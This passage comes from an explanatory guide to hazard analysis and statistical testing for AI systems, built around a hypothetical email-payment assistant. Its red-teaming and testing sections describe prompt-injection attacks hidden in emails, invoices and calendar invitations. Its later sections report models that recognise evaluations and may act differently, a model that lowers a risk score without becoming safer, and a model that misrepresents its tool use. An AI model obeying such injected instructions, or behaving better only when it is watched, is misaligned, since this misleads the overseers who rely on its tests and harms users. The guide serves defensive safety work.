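The risk priority numbers put the double payments first, although the lost deposits cost users two and a half times as much. The scores are ordinal, so they show which hazard is worse but not by how much. Multiplying them is only meaningful if the gaps between scores match real differences. Here, a severity of 9 is a thousand times as bad as a severity of 3, but multiplication treats it as three times as bad. A team that can estimate actual losses and frequencies should multiply those instead. If it can't, it should look at severity first and require action on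 every 9 or 10, however low the other two scores are.

### STPA and hazards with no broken part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed from 2004, looks at instructions instead of components. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Someone or something gave an unsafe instruction, or failed to give a necessary one, and this can happen when every part works as designed. Mylius describes four stages:

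1. Identify the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the assistant, a loss is that a user loses money, and a hazard is that the assistant pays someone the user didn't mean to pay.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. Take each control action, meaning each instruction that a controller gives, and ask how it could become unsafe.
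4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

The third stage uses the same four questions every time. The table applies them to two of the assistant's control actions.

| How the action becomes unsafe | The assistant asks the user to confirm a payment | The developer halts all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | It doesn't ask, because the fraudster's name matches an existing contact | Each specialist expects another to order the halt |
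| Giving it causes harm | It asks so often that users approve without reading | A false alarm blocks rent payments on the day they are due |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It asks after the bank has accepted the payment | The order comes after most of the money has gone |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | One approval covers all later payments to that recipient | The halt continues for days after the attack |

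An approval can last too long. Suppose a criminal breaks into a supplier's email account and sends the user new bank details. The assistant updates the contact and, because the user has already approved the recipient, pays without asking. The money is lost even though nothing has malfunctioned. From this analysis, the team derives a requirement that the assistant ask again whenever a recipient's account number changes, and it can trace the requirement to the hazard and the loss.

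Some of these hazards can arise without a criminal. Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to a hypothetical agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. They list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. In their example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The email assistant could also leak private information by copying the subject line of a therapist's invoice into the payment reference, where the other holder of a joint account can read it.

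Doshi and colleagues then turn each requirement into a rule that software outside the model can enforce. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or ask the user to confirm it. They tested the rules on a simplified mathematical model of the agent, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once they were added. This is strong evidence about the simplified model, but they had not yet built the system that would enforce such rules on a real agent.

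STPA is slower than FMEA, and its results depend heavily on the diagram. If the team forgets that a bookkeeper also has access to the mailbox, the questions in stage three won't cover the bookkeeper. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely anything is. Its advocates reply that the results justify the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, when the engineers' colleagues already knew which incidents had happened.

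Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled comparison of STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis with 21 students, most of them new to safety analysis. Fault tree analysis starts from a known accident and works backwards to the events that could combine to cause it. The students were trained in all three techniques and split into three groups of seven. Each group used every technique once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system), which produced nine group reports in total.

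| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the safety requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

With STPA, the students reported about a third more requirements than with FMEA and took about a quarter longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of everything there was to find. Their three figures add up to 100%, so each is only a technique's share of the combined list. The experiment gives modest support for STPA, since there were only three reports for each technique, all from beginners. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements but did not test whether any would prevent an accident, and none of the systems used AI.

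Several researchers now use language models to do the more repetitive parts of an STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues that this could reduce engineers' workload and make the analysis more consistent. But the tool is also one more system that can fail, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool to identify its hazards. For example, someone might tamper with the system description and so steer the analysis, or the tool might email a report while errors remain unresolved. A team that uses such a tool should at least check the system description and log every call to the model.

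### The premortem

A premortem is a way to bring out hazards that someone on the team already knows about but has never mentioned. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the version that psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone works alone to write down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

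In a premortem, the assistant's team might imagine that it is a year after launch and the company has had to withdraw the product. One person writes that the sales department promised a large customer a version without the confirmation step. Another writes that only one engineer knew how to halt payments, and she was on leave. A third writes that support staff spent six weeks recording complaints about odd payments as user error. These hazards come from how the company works, so an analysis of components would probably miss them. The premortem can't reveal what nobody in the room knows, which is a serious limit with a new kind of system. It produces a rough list of causes that someone still has to investigate.

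The common claim that the technique improves risk identification by 30% comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons, so some of the extra ones may have been worthless. As Collins points out, Klein's article reported the result as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons, which the experiment could not have shown.

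Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem under five conditions by asking 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had already failed reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. Once the students had thought of solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Confidence similarly fell more among those who did a premortem than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who worked alone and those who worked in groups. These results matter for a team that is too sure of its launch, but a drop in confidence does not necessarily mean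 that the team has found more hazards.

The best evidence on that point comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of experts scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the hard-to-predict problems that had occurred in the real project on which the scenario was based. One scenario about a torpedo can't settle how well the premortem works for AI, but the study did measure whether it helps people foresee real problems, which is what a safety team wants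 to know.

*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, covers 39 premortems on real projects at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each took about three hours, and participants listed 1,232 risks in total. Of 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 74% came from the premortems and 26% from later reviews that went through the work one activity at a time. This shows that a premortem is quick but misses a good many risks. It doesn't show that premortems are better than the later reviews, because the premortems came first, so any risk that both would have found was counted as theirs.

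### Red teaming and talking to the people affected

The methods so far depend on reasoning about the system. In exploratory red teaming, testers instead use the system and try to make it fail, working without a fixed script and following up anything that looks odd. With the assistant, they might hide an instruction in an image, a calendar invitation or the small print of a genuine invoice. They might also split it between two emails, each harmless by itself. This is the best way to find behaviour that nobody would have predicted from a diagram. Testers should save the mailbox and list their steps so that someone else can reproduce the failure.

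Testers tend to look for kinds of attack they already know, and they rarely use a product long enough to notice harms that take months to develop. A successful attack proves that a hazard exists, but an unsuccessful one proves very little. A team needs statistics to work out how many attempts it must make before it can call a failure rare. Hoffmann distinguishes whether a system can perform a malicious task at all, which red teaming can show, from how well it performs the task compared with existing means, which takes benchmarks and experiments to measure.

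Consulting the people a system affects is the best way to find hazards in ordinary use, because they can notice faults that the developer misses. In one of Hoffmann's cases, Arkansas introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. They knew something was wrong and complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the fault until long afterwards, when a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The algorithm had miscalculated the care of more than 19% of the people in the programme, partly because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy.

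The assistant's team should therefore talk to users before the launch, and to people who never chose to use the assistant, such as suppliers and joint account holders. The team will learn more by asking them to describe a normal week than by asking them to name hazards. A man who manages his elderly mother's email might mention that he approves her payments on his phone at work, without opening the messages behind them. That habit wouldn't appear in any diagram of the system, but it makes the confirmation step almost useless for her. The team can then identify hazards from situations like this one. Users are less help with rare or technical dangers such as hidden text, which few of them would think of.

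### Estimating what everyone missed

However many methods a team uses, it will want to know how many hazards it has missed. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake, gives a rough estimate. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many are marked.

Suppose two people review the assistant separately. The first finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If she would find half of any set of hazards, then her own 15 are half of the total, so the total is 30:

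estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of an estimated 30 hazards, so about 5 remain unfound. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. With an overlap of 8, the estimate would have been 10 or 11 remaining hazards, and with an overlap of 12, it would have been 2.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. Two security engineers with the same training will notice and miss the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the assistant has 60 hazards. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any of the 20 that are obvious to a security engineer, but only a 10% chance of finding any of the other 40. On average, each finds 20 hazards, and they have about 13 in common. The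 formula gives a total of about 30, which would leave 3 or 4 still to find, when about 33 actually remain.

A team can reduce this problem by choosing reviewers with different backgrounds, for example a security engineer and someone who has worked on a bank's fraud desk. If the reviewers are so different that they hardly look in the same places, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate will also be too high if the team doesn't notice when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. The reviewers have to work without seeing each other's lists. The Savannah River records can't support such an estimate. The later reviews were meant to add to the premortem's list, so nobody knows how many of the same risks the reviewers would have found independently.

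Two language models would probably make a poor pair of reviewers. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) compared how large models and people rated the harmfulness of smaller models. The large models' ratings agreed with each other, but not with those of students or experts. Rating harm is a different task from finding hazards, but if the same pattern holds, two models would produce very similar lists and make the search look almost complete. Comparing one model's list with a person's would be better. With any pair of reviewers, a low estimate of the remaining hazards is only a weak reason to stop looking, though a high one is a good reason to continue.

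### Turning the list into work

A list of hazards doesn't change a product by itself. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams (68 people in total) that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to address them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs.

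Each hazard therefore needs a test, a date, and a named owner with the authority to make the change. The test has to be specific enough that the system could fail it. Microsoft's *Measure potential harms* recommends preparing inputs likely to produce each harm, running them through the system, and judging the results by strict criteria set in advance. It advises testing a small set by hand first, to check that the criteria make sense, before automating the process. People should still run some tests by hand from time to time after that. The date should fall before the launch, or before whichever stage first exposes someone to the hazard.

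Here is part of the list for the assistant, with invented entries. Severity scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), as in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*.

| Hazard | Found by | Severity | Owner | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails | Past incidents | 3 | Head of model training | Plant instructions in test mailboxes and count attempted payments | 2 March |
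| One message diverts payments from every mailbox | STPA | 5 | Head of payments | Hold an unannounced drill and time the halt | 9 March |
| A known supplier's new bank details skip the confirmation step | STPA | 4 | Payments engineer | Change a recipient's account number and check that the assistant asks again | 2 March |
| The confirmation screen treats no answer as a yes | FMEA | 3 | App engineer | Leave the screen unanswered and check that no money moves | 23 February |
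| Support staff record fraud as user error | Premortem | 3 | Head of support | Submit staged complaints and see how many reach the safety team | 16 March |
| Carers approve payments without reading the emails | Consultation | 3 | Head of design | Include a wrong payment in a trial and count approvals | 16 March |

The real table would also give each owner's name, since job titles change hands.

The team will decide not to act on some hazards, and it should write down why. For the seller who takes a payment and never delivers, the entry might read: "Set aside on 3 February by the head of payments. Card issuers refund most of these losses, and we can't tell which sellers will default. Reconsider if the assistant starts to recommend sellers." Someone who reads this a year later can check whether the reason was sound and still applies, which they couldn't do if the entry read only "low priority".

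Without a record of the hazards, nobody can assign the work of addressing them or find out later whether anyone did it. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) nevertheless wrote nothing down when they ran premortems on government strategy, which they did quietly in a trusted group. They worried that the results would leak to the press or Congress, and that some participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. A company that faces lawsuits has a similar reason to be nervous about a document that lists everything its staff thought might go wrong. To protect people who speak frankly, the team can record each hazard, the decision and who made it, but leave out who raised the hazard.

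## How much testing it takes to show that a harm is rare

Suppose the assistant's team plants hostile instructions in 300 test mailboxes and the assistant obeys none of them. The team can work out how high the true rate of obeying might still be, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

If the assistant obeys a fraction p of hostile instructions, it ignores any one of them with probability 1 − p, and ignores n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

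(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three says that if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An AI assistant that obeys none of 300 hostile instructions in testing might still obey 1% of such instructions. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without complications can't rule out a complication rate of 6%.

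The 95% means that a true rate above the bound would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, since that chance also depends on what the team had reason to expect before the test. A team that had good reason to expect trouble should still be more worried after a clean result than one that didn't.

A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If the team then fixes the fault, it needs new trials to test the fix. A clean result on the same 300 would prove little, because the team has adjusted the assistant to pass them.

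The rule also depends on three assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** Testers often write many versions of a few basic attacks, and an assistant that resists one version will probably resist the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of versions of each attack, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the 300 trials were 25 versions each of 12 attacks, with ρ at 0.1, they would be worth about 88 independent trials, and the bound would rise to roughly 3.4%.
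- **The trials resemble real use.** The bound applies only to the kind of situation the team tested.
- **The scorer notices failures.** If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles. A scorer that looks only for payments would miss an assistant that forwards the user's password-reset emails. The team can check by feeding the scorer some known failures.

Readers also need to know what counts as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures don't include enough information to calculate the rate per response.

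### Testing only the dangerous situations

Suppose the team wants to show that the assistant takes at most one harmful action per million tasks. At 50 million tasks a month, that rate would still allow 50 harmful actions a month. By the rule of three, the team would need to check 3 million tasks, chosen at random from real use, and find no harmful actions.

Only about 300 of those tasks would contain a hostile instruction, because such instructions occur in 1 task in 10,000. The others would reveal nothing about whether the assistant obeys them. The team can instead test that situation directly, using the relation

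harmful actions per task = exposure × obedience rate.

If one task in 10,000 contains a hostile message and the model obeys 1% of those messages, it takes one harmful action per million tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the model obeys no more than 1% of hostile messages, the team needs 299 trials with such messages in which it never obeys, because a model that obeyed 1% of them would pass all 299 just under 5% of the time. Showing a rate of at most one harmful action per million by testing on ordinary tasks would take about 10,000 times as many trials.

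The smaller number of trials is enough only if the exposure figure is right. If hostile instructions occur in 1 task in 1,000, the same 299 trials are consistent with as many as 500 harmful actions a month instead of 50. The team can estimate exposure by searching a random sample of users' mail, but it will miss any attack it doesn't know how to recognise. Exposure can also rise quickly once criminals learn that the assistant makes payments.

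The trial attacks must also resemble real ones, which is harder to ensure because criminals change their methods. Suppose the assistant obeys 30% of the instructions hidden in calendar invitations and none of the others. If only one of the 299 trials uses an invitation, the team has a 70% chance of seeing no harmful actions. Once criminals discover the weakness, they'll send mostly invitations. If all 5,000 hostile instructions a month came that way, the assistant would take 1,500 harmful actions a month. The team could guard against this by running 299 trials for each kind of attack it knows about. Ten kinds would take 2,990 trials, still far fewer than 3 million.

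A conditional test also covers only the hazard it was designed for. The 3 million random tasks would have revealed other faults, such as the assistant paying a bill twice. The team should therefore test a smaller random sample of tasks as well.

### The 275 million miles

Self-driving cars brought this kind of calculation into public debate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the best-known result, that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

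A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. The most experienced developer at the time had logged about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations of safety would require hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

Safety engineers had done such calculations for decades. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineering mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's defence of the RAND result. Strigini wrote that the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and the system and its use stay the same.

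That last condition is difficult for AI developers to meet. After a model is updated, trials on the old version are no longer direct evidence of how the new one behaves, so a developer that updates every month can never accumulate years of evidence about a single system. Conditional tests help because 299 trials are few enough to repeat after every update. The same arithmetic limits what a few years without incidents can show about a safety team.

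### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a result should change anyone's beliefs, which an upper bound doesn't do. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model were unsafe, divided by its probability if the model were acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

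Suppose an unsafe model fails on a fraction p of prompts, and an acceptable one fails half as often. For a clean run of n prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Kaur applies this to 520 prompts, the number in a public test set called AdvBench. The figures in the last column are for a reader who initially thought the model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Remaining probability that the model is unsafe |
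|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 49% |

Finding no failures in the same 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of any kind of failure, or about one in 174 prompts. That is strong evidence about a common failure but almost no evidence about a rare one.

Kaur also finds that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one failure when the failure rate is above about 0.13%, and that the reverse is true below that rate. At a rate of 1%, for example, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure suggests that the model is the safer kind.

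Kaur then calculates how rare a failure can be before no test a developer can run is informative. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds that the model is unsafe, the limit is about 1 failure in 72,000 prompts. For rarer failures, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, which a safety case can combine.

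The limit depends on how often failures occur in the test, which can be much more often than in ordinary use. If the team tests random tasks, the assistant's target of one harmful action per million tasks is far beyond the limit, but if it tests hostile messages and the assistant obeys 1% of them, that rate is well within it.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A developer who considers the release 100 times as bad, and who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, needs a test with no failures to cut the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, that takes 915 prompts when the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, and 92,097 when it fails 0.01% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of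 detecting that a new model fails 0.5% of the time when the old one failed 1%, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

### Why a high success rate can mislead

Red teams often report the share of their attacks that succeed. Kaur argues that this is the wrong measure of how informative the attacks are, because that depends on whether they succeed more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones.

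Suppose a red team can get an unsafe version of the assistant to divert a payment in 90% of its campaigns, but succeeds in only 10% against an acceptable version. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of nine, because campaigns fail 10% of the time against the unsafe version and 90% of the time against the acceptable one. A fixed set of prompts that an unsafe version fails 0.1% of the time would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence.

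Another red team sends perfectly forged invoices, which would fool almost any assistant. Like the previous team, it succeeds 90% of the time against the unsafe version, but it also succeeds 85% of the time against the acceptable one. A failed campaign therefore reduces the odds that the assistant is unsafe by only a third.

To use this idea, the team needs to measure how often its red team succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. The assistant's developer could use the assistant as it was before safety training. Kaur also warns against counting every message in a campaign as a separate trial. A tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial.

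Kaur's paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and the formulas are sound under their assumptions. But the paper assumes its failure rates instead of measuring them, and its success rates of 90%, 85% and 10% are also illustrations, so a developer has to supply its own numbers.

### Forecasting the worst response

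A developer can learn more from each test by repeating it. An email that the assistant ignored once might succeed in one attempt in a thousand, and a single pass or fail doesn't show that probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, used such probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

Jones and colleagues estimated the probability p that each query would produce the harmful output, and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory predicts that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

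Here is a simplified example with invented figures for the assistant, using two points instead of ten:

| How rare the hostile email is | Chance that the assistant obeys it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1%, or 10^−3 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1%, or 10^−2 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6%, or 10^−1.33 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13%, or 10^−0.89 | Forecast |

The exponent shrank by a third, from 3 to 2, between the two measured points. A straight line on the converted scale means it shrinks by another third each time the emails become ten times rarer. With 5,000 hostile emails a month, the assistant would receive a 1-in-100,000 email about every 20 months. Even this low rate could matter, because a criminal who noticed that the email worked could send it to every user.

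Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores were normally distributed.

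These are impressive results for events that the tests never contained, but a factor of ten is the difference between 50 diverted payments a month and 500. The largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. The small tests and the larger sets came from the same source, so the experiment didn't show what happens when users start asking different things. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

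The overall risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. If a million independent attempts each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and fitting it more carefully can't reveal the missing one.

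Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the model itself so that its failures follow the forecast more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to protect a password, and by a factor of about 14 in a simulated maze with traps. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also warned that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, so they recommended checking the model with measurements not used in training.

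Other researchers estimate rare probabilities by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. Researchers then need far fewer samples to estimate how often the original model would give that answer.

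In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) test models in stages, without access to the models' internals. At each stage, they keep the prompts that produced the worst behaviour and generate more like them. If they keep the worst tenth each time, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models give extremely long answers. But they build their prompts from random numbers, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

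### When tests don't resemble real use

More trials make an estimate more precise, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks.

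OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. They counted the bad replies to forecast how the new model would behave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

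When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

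Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, some of which engineers could fix.

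A simulation of this kind with 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Even if all 1 million conversations were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about three per million, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The method works best for fairly common misbehaviour, and targeted tests are still necessary for rare and severe harms.

### When a model recognises the test

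A model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that this ability has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test or from real use, and used automated monitors to look for signs of this awareness in the original model's reasoning.

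| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model identified the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasoned that someone was testing its alignment | 1.20–26.80% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how people oversee it | 61.87–76.03% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise tests when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model thought about this unprompted, or that it behaved differently as a result. The other two rows are more worrying because they describe what the model considered while doing the task. OpenAI has since released newer models, and their rates may differ.

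Suppose the email assistant would obey 5% of hostile instructions in real use, but it recognises 99% of tests as tests and ignores the hostile instructions in them. In testing it would obey only 0.05%, and it would pass all 299 trials about 86% of the time. If it did, the team would report a rate of at most 1% when the real rate was 5%. Thousands more similar trials might produce a failure, but the estimate would still be far too low.

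More realistic tests can reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three of their measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Systems that take actions are harder to test this way, because a replay mustn't send real emails or move real money. For OpenAI's coding assistant, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the outside tools. They gave a third model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

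The assistant's team could do the same with emails from consenting users, inserting hostile instructions and connecting the assistant to a simulated payment system. The team should also measure how often the assistant identifies these replays as tests. If it does so much more often than it identifies real mail as a test, even a long run of clean results is weak evidence of what it will do after release.

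## Judging whether the safeguards are enough to go ahead

The assistant's team can use tests to estimate how often its safeguards fail, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is low enough to launch. The people who built the assistant shouldn't make that decision alone, because although they know it best, they also have the most to lose from a delay.

In one sensible arrangement, the head of the product proposes the launch and supplies the evidence, an engineer from another team looks for reasons to refuse, and the head of safety, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date, can stop the launch. Before any of them see the test results, they should write down the limit the assistant has to meet, the evidence they will accept, and what will happen if it falls short. A team that chooses its limit after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one the product already meets. When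 OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it had no rule for weighing its testers' unease against good numbers.

### Who decides at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before internal use and one before public release. Reviewers judge the model and its safeguards together, because a model with dangerous abilities may be acceptable if its safeguards are strong.

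日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes both reviews. Before employees can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of past work by Codex, the company's coding assistant. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and staff review the warnings that monitors raised during employee use. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or hold back a release, as Reuters reported it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

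Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision by approving or rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The November account adds only that the advisory group may examine the decision at each stage, so outsiders can't tell how many decisions it examines. Other developers divide this authority differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) notes that Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, internal safety councils approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

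### Building a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons for going ahead in a form that someone else can challenge. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

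A team can build one in four steps:

1. Make a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. "The assistant is safe" won't do, because it doesn't mention a use, a setting or an amount of harm.
2. Give the argument, which breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it.
3. Attach evidence to each of the smaller claims.
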